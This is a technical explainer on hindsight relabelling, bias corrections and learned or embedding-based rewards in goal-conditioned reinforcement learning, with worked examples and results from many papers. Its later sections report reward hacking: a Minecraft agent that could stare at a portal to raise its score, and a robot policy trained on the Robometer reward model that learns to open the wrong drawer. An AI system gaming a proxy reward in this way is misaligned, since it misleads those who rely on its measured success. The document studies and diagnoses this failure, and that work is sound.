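
### Why the normalising term matters

The term $\log Z(\psi)$ corrects for tasks on which high rewards are easy to get. Suppose there are two tasks, which come up equally often, and two possible trajectories, which are equally likely under the environment's dynamics.

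| | Task one | Task two |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the first trajectory | 10 | 1 |
| Reward of the second trajectory | 9 | 3 |
| $\log Z$ | 10.31 | 3.13 |
| First trajectory after subtracting $\log Z$ | −0.31 | −2.13 |
| Second trajectory after subtracting $\log Z$ | −1.31 | −0.13 |

For task one, $\log Z = \log(e^{10} + e^{9}) = 10.31$, and for task two it is $\log(e^{1} + e^{3}) = 3.13$. Relabelling by raw reward would assign both trajectories to task one, leaving the agent with no examples for task two. With $\log Z$ subtracted, the first trajectory goes to task one with probability 86%, and the second goes to task two with probability 77%. Adding 100 to every reward on task one would also raise its $\log Z$ by 100, so these probabilities would not change.

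Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot whose tasks were to run at different target speeds. They added a constant to the reward for one speed. Without the normalising term, relabelling assigned that speed to a disproportionate share of the experience, and the policy was much worse. With the term, the constant made no difference.

Nobody can sum over all possible trajectories in a real environment, so their algorithm estimates $\log Z$ from a batch of recorded experience. A trajectory's score on a task therefore depends on how well the other trajectories in the batch did on that task. Suppose a third task offers rewards of up to 100, but the two recorded trajectories earn only 2 and 0 on it. The estimate of $\log Z$ from these two is 2.13, so the first trajectory scores −0.13, higher than its score on task one. It would probably become an example for task three, despite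 being a very poor attempt at that task. The example may still be useful for training, since it is the best attempt available, but task three would be a bad guess about what the agent was trying to do.

### When the answer is the final state

HER's simplest strategy labels an episode with its last state. To get this from the posterior, Eysenbach and colleagues set the reward for each goal to 0 at every step, except that the last step's reward is minus infinity if the episode ends in a state other than the goal. The total reward is then 0 for the final state and minus infinity for every other goal. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the posterior puts all its probability on the final state.

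A finite penalty doesn't have this effect. Suppose ending in the wrong cell of the nine-cell corridor costs $c$, and all nine cells are equally common and equally difficult goals. The probability that the final cell was the goal is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 8e^{-c}}$$

This is 25% for $c = 1$ and 95% for $c = 5$. It approaches 100% as $c$ grows but never reaches it, because every other goal keeps some weight as long as the penalty for missing it is finite. Certainty that the final state was the goal therefore requires the infinite penalty. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this reward is rarely the measure of success people care about. HER itself trains with a reward of −1 or 0 per step, which differs from the reward that would justify its label.

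### Relabelling by inference in practice

A replay buffer usually holds separate transitions, and the algorithm then uses an action value in place of the trajectory's total reward:

$$q(\psi \mid s, a) \propto p(\psi)\, e^{Q(s,a,\psi) - \log Z(\psi)}$$

The code evaluates each transition in a batch on each task in the batch, subtracts the estimated $\log Z$, and draws a new label for half of the transitions. The label can be a goal the episode never reached. In a small grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues recorded one walk from A to B and another from C to D that crossed it. From A, both B and D are plausible goals, because the agent could switch to the second walk where the two cross. Q-learning learned to reach every goal with these labels, but only the goals in the top row with final-state labels.

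They then compared five ways of labelling on six simulated tasks, which included walking with a four-legged robot, turning a knob with a robotic finger and reaching with robot arms. The labels were goals chosen by inference, final states, later states from the same episode, random goals or the original goals. Agents trained with inferred goals learned at least as fast as those trained with any of the other labels. Final-state labels worked well on some tasks but were worse than random goals on others. Random goals were surprisingly competitive when the number of training updates per step was well chosen. When success was made much harder to achieve on two of the reaching tasks, only the agents trained with inferred goals made any progress.

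The method also works for tasks other than reaching a place. For a two-legged walker, each task weighted height, speed, foot position and effort differently, and relabelling by inference again led to faster learning than relabelling at random or not at all.

When Eysenbach and colleagues relabelled all of the experience instead of half, the agent often learned less well than it did with no relabelling. They suspect that the original goals, most of which the agent missed, supply useful examples of failure. By their theorem, the fully relabelled buffer fit the ideal collection better, so a better fit didn't ensure better learning.

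Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at a similar method independently of the exact posterior. They draw a set of random candidate tasks, compute how the new trajectory would have scored on each, and compare those scores with the scores of recent trajectories on the same task. The new label is the task on which the trajectory ranks highest. In the two-task example, this gives the same labels as the posterior, because the first trajectory is the better one on task one and the second is the better one on task two. A cheaper version, *advantage relabelling*, picks the task with the largest difference between the reward earned and the reward the current policy would expect:

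$$R_\psi(\tau) - V(s_0, \psi)$$

On five simulated environments, both versions learned faster and performed better in the end than training with random or original labels. In two environments where the agent had to reach a point while saving energy and avoiding an obstacle, they also beat HER, which changes only the target point. For example, if the agent takes a curved path, HER moves the target to the end of the path and leaves the obstacle where it was. The ranking method also places an obstacle inside the curve, since only then would a curved path be better than a straight one.

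Li, Pinto and Abbeel also tested how well the labels recover the real task, which few papers on relabelling do. They ran a fully trained policy on 1,000 random tasks and had each method infer the task from 100 candidates. They then compared the weight on saving energy in the true and inferred tasks. The ranking method's weights were fairly close to the true ones, with some noise. Advantage relabelling was slightly more precise but failed when the true weight was very high, and raw reward did poorly throughout. But the policy was already competent, and behavior from early in training, when relabelling is most useful, is much less informative about the task.

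### Labels inferred from a latent distance

Inferring a goal requires a reward for every candidate goal, and in many systems that reward would be a latent distance. Suppose an agent takes the optimal 8-step walk from (0,0) to (2,0) in the corridor, and the code picks a label by comparing the walk's total penalty with the smallest possible penalty for each goal. This comparison is advantage relabelling with a perfect value function and no discount.

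| Code | Candidate goal | Penalty of the walk | Smallest possible penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path position | (1,3) | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Path position | (2,1) | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| Path position | (2,0) | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Coordinates | (1,3) | 12.46 | 4.65 | 7.81 |
| Coordinates | (2,1) | 13.30 | 12.30 | 1.00 |
| Coordinates | (2,0) | 17.83 | 16.00 | 1.83 |

With path positions, the raw penalty is smallest for goals in the middle of the corridor, because the middle is closest to the walk as a whole. Subtracting the smallest possible penalty gives the right answer, (2,0).

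With coordinates as the embedding, the best label is (2,1). Under the resulting reward, an agent with goal (2,0) would have earned more by staying at the start, so the perfect walk to (2,0) looks like a slightly inefficient trip to (2,1), the cell before it. A misleading embedding can therefore corrupt the inferred labels as well as the reward. Final-state relabelling avoids this problem because it chooses the label without measuring distance.

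### A hypothetical goal and a claim about purpose

The new label has two different uses. In value learning it is hypothetical, because the record contains only what the action did, and that outcome is scored for the new goal $g'$ regardless of what the agent wanted.

In imitation, the training code treats the recorded action as the correct one for reaching $g'$. This assumes that the agent that took the action was pursuing $g'$, or at least acted as an agent pursuing it would, which can be false. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) relabels expert demonstrations with states the expert passed on the way, explicitly assuming that the demonstration is the fastest route from each of its states to every later one.

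Suppose an expert fetches a key, walks past a window and unlocks a door. If we relabel the recording with the window as the goal, it becomes a demonstration of how to reach the window that includes fetching the key. A policy that imitates it will fetch the key whenever someone sends it to the window, even though the expert was going to the door and only passed the window on the way. Value learning doesn't depend on what the expert intended, because a value learner would count the detour as extra steps and prefer a direct route once it has data on one.

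Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that an agent can reach a goal by accident without being able to stay there, for example when an object slides through the target position. They count an episode as a success only if the object is at the target when the episode ends. If the training code instead ends the relabelled episode when the object first reaches the target, the agent learns from the push that sent the object past the target as if that push had successfully delivered it.

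When an attempt fails, the final-state label discards the goal the agent was pursuing, which is what an observer would want to know. Suppose 95% of agents in the corridor are heading for (2,0) and 5% for (2,1). One of them walks seven steps, runs out of time and ends at (2,1). The final-state label is (2,1), with certainty. If the penalty for ending in the wrong cell is 2 instead of infinity, and the two goals are equally hard, the weights are $0.95\,e^{-2} = 0.13$ for (2,0) and 0.05 for (2,1). The posterior probability that the agent was heading for (2,0) is therefore 72%. Inferring another agent's aims from its outcomes requires knowing how common each goal is, which HER does not need.

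Even the full posterior can treat a chance outcome as the intended one. Suppose the agent pulls the lever that sends it to one of ten rooms at random, and it lands in room 3. Under the all-or-nothing reward, $D(\tau)$ and $Z$ for room 3 are both 1/10, so the formula gives an agent that wants room 3 a probability of 1 of landing there. No real agent could achieve that, because the lever is random. The posterior still assigns probability 1 to room 3 being the goal, although agents with any of the ten goals might have pulled the lever for the same reason.

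The version for single transitions does better because it uses the expected reward of the action and ignores how that pull turned out. If landing in the wrong room gives a reward of −5, a pull has an expected reward of −4.5 whichever room is the goal, so the posterior over the ten rooms stays uniform. This works only if the action values are correct.

### What chance does to relabelled successes

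Value learning doesn't require the agent's original goal, but it does require examples of failure. Suppose a careful action reaches a goal with probability 0.6 and a reckless one with probability 0.1. Relabelling replaces the goal of each failed attempt with the outcome it reached, so a value function trained only on relabelled successes has no examples of either action missing the original goal. It therefore estimates that both actions are certain to succeed.

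HER also keeps the original records, which makes the error smaller. For example, 900 reckless attempts at the goal might produce 90 successes, and 100 careful attempts might produce 60. With four relabelled copies of each success added, the reckless action appears to work in 450 of 1,260 records (36%) and the careful one in 300 of 340 (88%). The careful action still ranks higher, but the ranking can flip when the safer option takes longer, as it did for the lever and the five-step walk.

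By contrast, a policy that imitates the successes is reckless 60% of the time, because 90 of the 150 successes came from the reckless action. That action produced most of the successes only because the agent tried it so often. Imitation lowers the rate of reckless actions from 90% and doubles the success rate from 15% to 30%, but always being careful would give 60%.

Blier and Ollivier turned the bias of the value estimates into a general counterexample. Take any environment with a finite number of states $S$, and add one action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there forever. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the goal. A frozen agent therefore collects $1/(1-\gamma)$ if it landed in the goal and nothing otherwise. The chance of landing there is $1/S$, so apart from the reward in the current state, the new action is worth

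$$\frac{\gamma}{S(1-\gamma)}$$

As with the lever, the chance estimated from HER's records is much higher, because every label taken from the future matches the landing state. The proof requires only that HER's estimate exceed $1/S$, which holds in every such environment, for every goal and from every state that isn't frozen. Blier and Ollivier compare the error to the human bias of judging an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened.

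Their proof that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments starts from $\mu(s,a,s',g)$, which is how often HER trains on a given combination of state, action, next state and goal. The bias arises when knowing the goal $g$ also tells you something about $s'$ that $s$ and $a$ don't. In a deterministic environment this is impossible, because $s$ and $a$ already determine $s'$. The frequency therefore splits into

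$$\mu(s,a,s',g) = \tilde{\mu}(s,a,g)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

where $P$ is the environment's true behavior. Relabelling changes how often the learner practices each combination of state, action and goal, but not what happens in it. The average update is then an ordinary Q-learning step with different weights on the combinations. The proof also requires that every state be reachable from every other and that the agent sometimes try every action, so that no combination has a weight of zero. With finitely many states, the only values at which learning settles are then the correct ones.

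### Correcting the values

*USHER* corrects the bias by using one goal for the reward and another for the policy, much as other systems do. The value function becomes $Q(s, a, g_r, g_\pi)$, the return for reaching $g_r$ while the policy acts on $g_\pi$. Relabelling changes only $g_r$, so the learner can still estimate where the agent tends to end up when the policy is given $g_\pi$.

The correction weights each record by how surprising the label was. Let $f(g \mid s,a)$ be the probability that relabelling would pick $g$ before the outcome of the action is known, and $f(g \mid s')$ the same probability afterwards. (Both also depend on the policy's goal and on the time left.) Weights alone can't bring back failures that aren't in the data, so the method draws a share $\alpha$ of its goals independently of the outcome and uses the weight

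$$W = \frac{f(g \mid s,a)}{\alpha f(g \mid s,a) + (1-\alpha) f(g \mid s')}$$

For the reckless action, $f(g \mid s,a)$ is 0.1, and $f(g \mid s')$ is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a success gets a weight of 0.18 and a failure a weight of 2. If 10 of 100 records with an independent goal are successes, and all 100 relabelled records are successes, the unweighted success rate is 55%. With the weights, the 110 successes count as 20 and the 90 failures as 180, which gives the correct success rate of 10%.

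In practice the value network learns these probabilities through a second output, and the researchers clip the weights to keep training stable. They compared the method with HER in environments where chance matters:

| Task | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing a ball with a mobile robot, with wind half the time | 55% | 75% |
| Driving around an unreliable shortcut, in simulation | about 50% | near 100% |
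| The same on a real robot, shortcut blocked | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

At a simulated traffic light, the agent trained with HER ran the red light, while the agent trained with the corrected method waited. The two methods performed equally well on deterministic robot-arm tasks, though the corrected method needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. The real-robot result is too small to be strong evidence. In the throwing task, the wind stays the same for a whole throw and the agent can't observe it, which violates an assumption of the proof. The corrected method's estimates of success were too low there, but it still outperformed HER.

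Other corrections have had mixed success. ARCHER (2018) gives relabelled and original records different weights, which can reduce the bias but isn't guaranteed to remove it. A later method, Bias-Corrected HER, calculates its weights by assuming that the next state doesn't depend on the goal in the record. *USHER* argues that this assumption is wrong, because relabelling takes the goal from what happened next.

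Blier and Ollivier's algorithm, δ-DQN, avoids hindsight goals. It makes two updates for each transition. The first raises the value of the action for the goal that the current state already satisfies, which replaces the reward that the agent would almost never receive. The second moves the value for an independently drawn goal towards the discounted value of the next state, and drawing that goal independently keeps the estimate unbiased.

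In a test environment with the freezing action, δ-DQN learned to reach its goals while HER failed. Without that action, HER was more efficient. HER also solves a robot box-pushing task on which δ-DQN learned nothing. δ-DQN's unbiased updates vary so much between samples that learning can stall. For a nearly deterministic robot, a biased method with informative samples, such as HER, may well be the better choice.

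### Imitating past successes

Many methods skip the value function and train a policy to repeat whatever actions preceded each outcome. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, worked out what such a policy converges to with unlimited data. By Bayes' rule, it is

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) \propto Q(s, a, g)\, \beta(a \mid s)$$

where $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, whatever its goal was, and $Q$ is the probability of $g$ among the outcomes that followed, with later ones discounted. The 60% in the example above comes from this formula, since $0.1 \times 0.9$ is 0.09 for the reckless action and $0.6 \times 0.1$ is 0.06 for the careful one.

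Multiplying by $Q$ favors actions that are more likely to reach the goal, so the new policy is at least as good as $\beta$. But $\beta$ averages the agent's behavior over all the goals it was pursuing, so if the agent already acted differently for different goals, the averaging removes those differences.

Suppose action A leads to outcome 1 with probability 0.6 and to outcome 2 with probability 0.4, and action B does the reverse. The optimal policy always chooses A when the goal is outcome 1 and B when it is outcome 2, and it succeeds 60% of the time. If an agent already follows this policy and both goals are equally common, it chooses each action half the time overall. Imitating the episodes that ended in outcome 1 then gives a policy that chooses A for that goal only 60% of the time and succeeds 52% of the time, a relative drop of 13%. The success rate stays at 52% no matter how often the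 data collection and imitation are repeated.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues use an example with continuous actions, where the loss also happens to be about 13%. They prove that in some environments repeated rounds make the policy steadily worse. Larger networks and more data don't help, because the error is in what the policy is trained to match.

The harm from averaging depends on the tasks. If different goals take the agent through different states, there is nothing to average. If they call for similar actions, pooling the data can help by reducing noise. Averaging does the most harm when goals share states but need different actions, which is more likely with a wide range of goals and random outcomes. Repeatedly imitating successes does work in the single-goal case, where it reduces the reckless action from 90% to 60%, then 20%, then 4%. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues also show that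 a simple modification of the method guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

In recent work on robots that learn under human supervision, researchers question the recorded action instead of the goal. A person watches the robot and steps in when it goes wrong, which produces a few corrections and much more experience of the robot acting alone. Earlier methods imitate much of that solo experience, as if the robot had been right whenever nobody intervened. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) objects that an action can be poor even in a successful run.

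The method, SeRA, keeps the task and replaces the action. It shows the old observations to later versions of the policy, which have learned from more corrections, and if they agree, it uses the newest version's choice as the new label. The later versions can all share an error, so SeRA trains the policy to accept any action no farther from the new label than the robot's old action was, instead of copying the label exactly.

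On a real tomato-picking task, SeRA succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 40% for a method that learned from the human corrections alone, with the same feedback and training budget. In five simulated tasks, it also beat methods that imitate the robot's old actions. These experiments show that a robot can learn from its past experience without treating what it did as what it should have done, though they don't test goal relabelling. SeRA still assumes that a good action lies within the accepted distance of the new label.

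## Complete systems in which one encoder both directs and scores

When one encoder both directs the policy and computes its reward, a single encoding error can affect both the command and the reward. If the encoder gives two different goals the same vector, the policy receives the same command for both, and reaching either one earns the highest reward. The failure doesn't show up in the training curves, as with the earlier encoder that ignored a coin on the table.

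### Two cubes and one vector

Suppose a red cube and a blue cube lie beside a tray. A person shows the robot a photograph of one cube in the tray, the red one half the time and the blue one otherwise. The encoder records that one cube is in the tray and the other is outside, but not which is which. The red cube is slightly easier to reach, and the robot never drops anything. The table compares this encoder with one that records color.

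| Encoder for the command | Encoder for the reward | Attempts rewarded as successes | Attempts with the right cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores color | Ignores color | 100% | 50% |
| Ignores color | Records color | 50% | 50% |
| Records color | Ignores color | 100% | 50% |
| Records color | Records color | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the robot always delivers the red cube and earns full reward. Using the better encoder only for the reward doesn't improve the robot's behavior, because the command still doesn't identify the cube. But the reward stays at 50%, which reveals that something is wrong. Using the better encoder only for the command lets the robot tell the requests apart, but gives it no incentive to do so.

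The failure therefore stays hidden when the reward doesn't distinguish the two goals, which can happen even with separate encoders. Sharing one encoder guarantees that any goals merged in the command are also merged in the reward. Suppose each of two encoders merges 10% of all pairs of goals. If their errors are independent, both merge only 1% of pairs, whereas with one encoder in both roles, failures are hidden for the full 10%. Two encoders trained the same way on the same images will probably share many errors, so a second encoder is a better check if it was trained differently.

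The second encoder doesn't have to be used in training. If it scores the finished attempts from the first row, its scores will conflict with the first encoder's on half of them, and a person can review those. An external success test that records which cube is in the tray works even if neither encoder represents color. Relabelled successes can't provide this check, because a state always matches its own vector.

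This argument applies only to differences that the encoder loses. If the encoder records color but gives it little weight, the policy can still learn to distinguish commands by color, and only the reward becomes less accurate.

### The case for sharing

Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, argue that a robot's own encoder is a cheap source of rewards. Their robot arm uses a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It learned to put a small cube into a container from 245 demonstrations. They propose to encode the final image of each successful demonstration with the policy's frozen image encoder, and then score a new attempt by

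$$\exp(-d/\tau)$$

where $d$ is the average squared distance from its final image to the nearest of these examples and $\tau$ sets how strict the score is. This needs no second model and no additional training data. If the policy has already encoded the image, the reward can reuse the result.

Sharing the encoder also lets the agent propose, follow and score goals in one space. Nair and colleagues rely on this because their imagined goals are vectors with no corresponding images. A separate reward encoder would first need an image of each goal to score it.

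The third advantage is that the command and the reward always depend on the same details. In the second row of the table, the same behavior earns full reward on half the attempts and none on the rest, and nothing in the command distinguishes the two cases. If the two encoders differed on lighting instead of color, the resulting noise in the reward would slow learning with no benefit. A shared encoder that ignores lighting avoids this noise.

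Schaffer and colleagues have not yet reported any improvement from their reward. Their existing policy, trained by imitation, succeeded in 28 of 50 trials. They plan to test the score on near misses, such as a cube still held above the container, and to plot it alongside independently checked success. At first, they reward only the end of an attempt, because similarity to the final scene usually doesn't rise steadily during the attempt.

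Some evidence suggests that a policy's features contain the information needed for scoring. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained linear predictors on the frozen features of a robot policy, using recorded successes and failures. In comparisons between attempts at the same task and time step, the predictors ranked about 92% of pairs correctly. Using a predictor to choose among the policy's proposed actions raised success at pushing a plate from 26.7% to 44.3%. It also helped on a wine-rack task, but not on every task.

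These predictors learned from true outcomes how much weight to give each feature, whereas a plain distance uses whatever weights the encoder has. The result is therefore good evidence for sharing features, but weaker evidence for using the distance between them as a reward.

### A reward with its own embedding

Systems that use one encoder both to direct the policy and to compute its reward, such as those of Nair and colleagues and Mendonca and colleagues, have worked when judged by true positions, though not with every distance measure.

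Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, give the reward an embedding of its own. Their system, DISCERN, trains it through a guessing game:

1. The policy receives a goal image $g$ and acts for a fixed number of steps, ending in state $s_T$.
2. A second network receives the final image and has to pick out $g$ from a set that also contains $K$ decoys, which are other images from the agent's experience.
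3. Training adjusts the embedding $\xi$ to make the correct guess more likely.
4. The policy's reward is the cosine similarity between $\xi(s_T)$ and $\xi(g)$, or zero if that is negative.

The network assigns the true goal the probability

$$\frac{\exp(\beta\,\xi(s_T)\cdot\xi(g))}{\exp(\beta\,\xi(s_T)\cdot\xi(g)) + \sum_k \exp(\beta\,\xi(s_T)\cdot\xi(d_k))}$$

where $d_k$ are the decoys and $\beta = K+1$. With three decoys, a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and 0.2 to each decoy gives a probability of 85%. Anything that the agent can't control is useless for guessing, because it doesn't depend on the goal the agent received. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, for example, DISCERN learned to match the submarine's position and ignore the fish.

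The guessing game alone doesn't require the final scene to resemble the goal. In the scene with two cubes, the robot could move its arm left for red and right for blue, and the network could learn to guess the goal from the arm's position. DISCERN discourages this in two ways. It uses the same embedding for the final image and the goal, and its relabelling teaches the network to match an episode's final image with images from the episode's last few steps. Neither guarantees that the agent moves the right cube, so an external test is still necessary.

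DISCERN's separation is also incomplete. Warde-Farley and colleagues build $\xi$ on the policy's image features to avoid training a second image network. Training the reward can't change these features, but any detail missing from them is unavailable to both the policy and the reward.

The experimenters compared DISCERN with rewards based on an autoencoder, an adversarial network and pixel distance, using the same policy architecture and relabelling for all four. In two Atari games, they counted a goal as reached if the player's character ended no further from its target than 10% of the playable area in each direction. DISCERN reached a large share of the goals, while none of the alternatives did so reliably. The autoencoder used the same kind of image features as DISCERN, so the training objective made a large difference even without an independent image network.

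DISCERN did better on several simulated physics tasks, but not all. Measuring each coordinate separately showed what the agent had learned to match. When balancing a pole on a cart, it matched the cart's position but not the pole's angle. Gravity made most of the goals in that task unstable, so the difficulty of control may have contributed to the failure as much as the embedding did. Every method had negligible success on a robot manipulator task. In a three-dimensional maze, DISCERN matched the positions of the wall and horizon in the goal image but not the agent's location and viewpoint.

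### Frozen encoders and blocked gradients

Freezing a shared encoder keeps the reward from changing during training, so a goal vector stored earlier still represents the same goal. But freezing can't recover differences the encoder doesn't capture. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a reward network on top of frozen image and text encoders to predict how far a video has progressed towards completing an instruction. When the video and instruction are unrelated, the target is zero. The training also plays parts of successful videos backwards, so that the network learns to lower its estimate when, for example, a robot appears to drop a cup.

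The policy and the reward network both receive the written instruction. The system achieved twice the success of competing methods in simulation and improved real two-armed robot policies fivefold. During online training, a human supervisor also gave a bonus for true success, so the learned reward alone may not have been enough to produce these gains.

If the encoder keeps training, it matters which losses can change it. If the value loss can change an encoder that also computes the reward, the encoder could learn to give every image the same vector. Every latent distance would then be zero, which the value network can predict perfectly, so nothing in the value loss would push the encoder away from this useless solution. Park and colleagues use a stop-gradient to keep the policy's training from changing their goal embedding, and their reward doesn't use the embedding. DISCERN instead keeps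 the reward's training from changing the policy's features.

### MineCLIP as command, reward and judge

Two Minecraft systems used the same pretrained model, MineCLIP, in different ways. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained MineCLIP on 640,000 pairs of short YouTube clips and transcripts. The model turns a sentence or a 16-frame clip into a vector, so that matching sentences and clips get similar vectors.

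Their agent used MineCLIP both to direct the policy and to compute its reward. The policy received the instruction's text embedding along with MineCLIP's features for the current image. The reward was the probability that the last 16 frames matched this instruction rather than several alternatives, minus the probability of guessing correctly at random. On eight tasks with a success condition in the game's code, the agent also received a bonus for meeting that condition. The table gives success rates in percent.

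| Task | MineCLIP and success bonus | Hand-written reward | Success bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

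MineCLIP's guidance raised the average success rate from 7% to 37%, compared with 45% for the hand-written reward, though some rates varied widely among the three training runs. This is one of the better cases for sharing an encoder, because the game determined success and the animal tasks included the wrong animals as distractors. A later agent that learned all twelve of the paper's tasks by imitating successful episodes sheared sheep 73.5% of the time, so the low rates for sheep don't mean that the embedding merged the goals.

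The same embedding could still produce a bad reward. When the task was to find a portal, an agent rewarded with the raw probability could learn to stare at the portal instead of approaching it. Fan and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the change in probability since the previous step. As with a shaping potential, the intermediate changes cancel out, so staring earns nothing extra. However, the same formula reduced success at hunting cows from 83.5% to zero.

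The other four tasks, such as digging a hole and finding an ocean, had no success condition in the code. MineCLIP therefore directed the agent, provided its only reward and classified each episode as a success or failure. By this measure, the agent dug a hole in 91.6% of episodes and laid carpet in 97.6%. To check the classifications, people chose 100 successful and 100 failed episodes per task, and MineCLIP's labels matched theirs almost perfectly. This is independent evidence, but an agent that maximizes MineCLIP's score may fail in ways that the hand-picked episodes don't include. Agreement was also much lower for clips of more complex tasks such as building a house.

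In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) used MineCLIP to direct an agent but not to reward it. They started with VPT, a model that had learned to predict players' mouse and keyboard actions from 70,000 hours of video. They relabelled recorded play with the MineCLIP embedding of a later clip as the goal, and trained the model to imitate the actions that led to that clip. A small additional network converts the embedding of a written instruction into a clip embedding.

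That translation suggests that the text and video embeddings weren't interchangeable as commands, although they were comparable enough to compute a reward. The translated vectors worked better than giving the policy text embeddings directly. The goal also tended to have little effect on the policy's actions, so the system exaggerates the difference between the actions it predicts with the goal and without it. With this adjustment, the agent collected 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt.

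With suitable written instructions, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt, 4.9 times as much wood and 22 times as many seeds as an earlier VPT agent without instructions. These counts come from the game, not from MineCLIP. The agent reliably completed 12 of 13 tasks. When it was told first to gather materials and then to use them, it built a tower in 50% of attempts and made planks in 70%.

STEVE-1 also sometimes made the same kind of error as in the two-cube example. Given a video of someone punching a cow, it might punch the nearest animal instead. Lifshitz and colleagues think MineCLIP's embeddings encourage this generalization, which is useful when no cow is nearby. They found that similar mistakes became less common with more training data, so the embedding was probably not the only cause.

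Scoring episodes with MineCLIP did not reveal all of the agent's confusions between goals. For eleven video goals, the experimenters checked whether episodes with a given command came closest to that goal in the embedding. The episodes did, except for confusion between digging and getting dirt, and between swimming and going underwater. When the experimenters watched the same episodes, they also found confusion between breaking leaves and breaking wood, and between swimming and exploring. They acknowledge that their judgements were subjective.

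These systems differ in too many ways to provide a controlled comparison of MineCLIP as a reward and as a command. In *MineDojo*, MineCLIP served as both, and the policy learned mostly by reinforcement learning, whereas STEVE-1 started from a strong pretrained policy and was trained to imitate recorded play. *MineDojo* used text embeddings as goals, while STEVE-1 used video embeddings. Their observations, tasks and measures of success also differed. STEVE-1 can't run in the *MineDojo* environment because its actions are incompatible.

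One experiment in *MineDojo* partly separates directing from scoring. An agent that had practiced the twelve tasks succeeded 1.3% of the time when given a new instruction, to hunt a pig. After a little more training with MineCLIP's reward, it succeeded 46% of the time, while an agent trained from scratch with the same amount of experience never succeeded. The embedding was useful for scoring the new goal before the policy had learned to follow it.

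### Robots rewarded by vision-language models

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the general form of the shared design. The embedding of an image or sentence represents the goal, and the reward is the cosine similarity between that embedding and the embedding of what the agent sees. *Reward-Zero* (2026) applies the same idea to text by comparing a description of the current scene with a description of the goal.

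Many recent systems use such a model either to direct the policy or to compute its reward, but not both. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), cosine similarity provides the reward, but the policy's observations come directly from the underlying state. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) deliberately separates the command from the reward. The robot may receive the instruction "pull the handle toward you" but earn reward for opening the drawer. This lets the system try different wordings without changing what counts as success, whereas with a shared embedding each new wording would also change the reward.

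A learned reward can keep rising even when the agent never completes its task. This happened when Quevedo and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained an agent on a nut-assembly task with yes-or-no rewards from a vision-language model. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), embedding similarity also gave unreliable rewards and made training unstable. In the same paper, learning a reward from a vision-language model's ratings did better than all the alternatives on six of seven tasks.

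Reward curves for recorded videos are weak evidence against this danger. In *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025), the similarity to "open cupboard" rises until the cupboard is open and then falls, as it should, but the person who made that video wasn't trying to maximize the score.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is harder to notice because true success rises at the same time. A simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against a written instruction. The experimenters checked each attempt against the simulator's record of the drawers.

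| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained with Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Trained with true task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

The policy and Robometer don't share an encoder, and the policy had only one task, so an ambiguous command can't explain the errors. Here, only the reward fails to distinguish between the drawers. When the experimenters changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

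Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a failure that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. The first comparison, a common check, would have missed this problem because most failures accomplished very little.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalizes departures from the initial policy. If $p_0(c)$ is the initial frequency of outcome $c$, its new frequency is

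$$p(c) \propto p_0(c)\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big]$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Here the averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt earned the average for its type, then with $1/\beta = 2$ successes would rise to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%, close to the measured results. The wrong outcome doesn't have to score higher than the right one to become more common.

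This also limits how much a stricter threshold can help. *VLAW* (2026) greatly reduced false successes by accepting an attempt only if its vision-language model gave the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8. That works if the model is less certain about failures than about successes. But in one set of drawer experiments, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures passed Robometer's own success threshold, compared with only 73% of the true successes.

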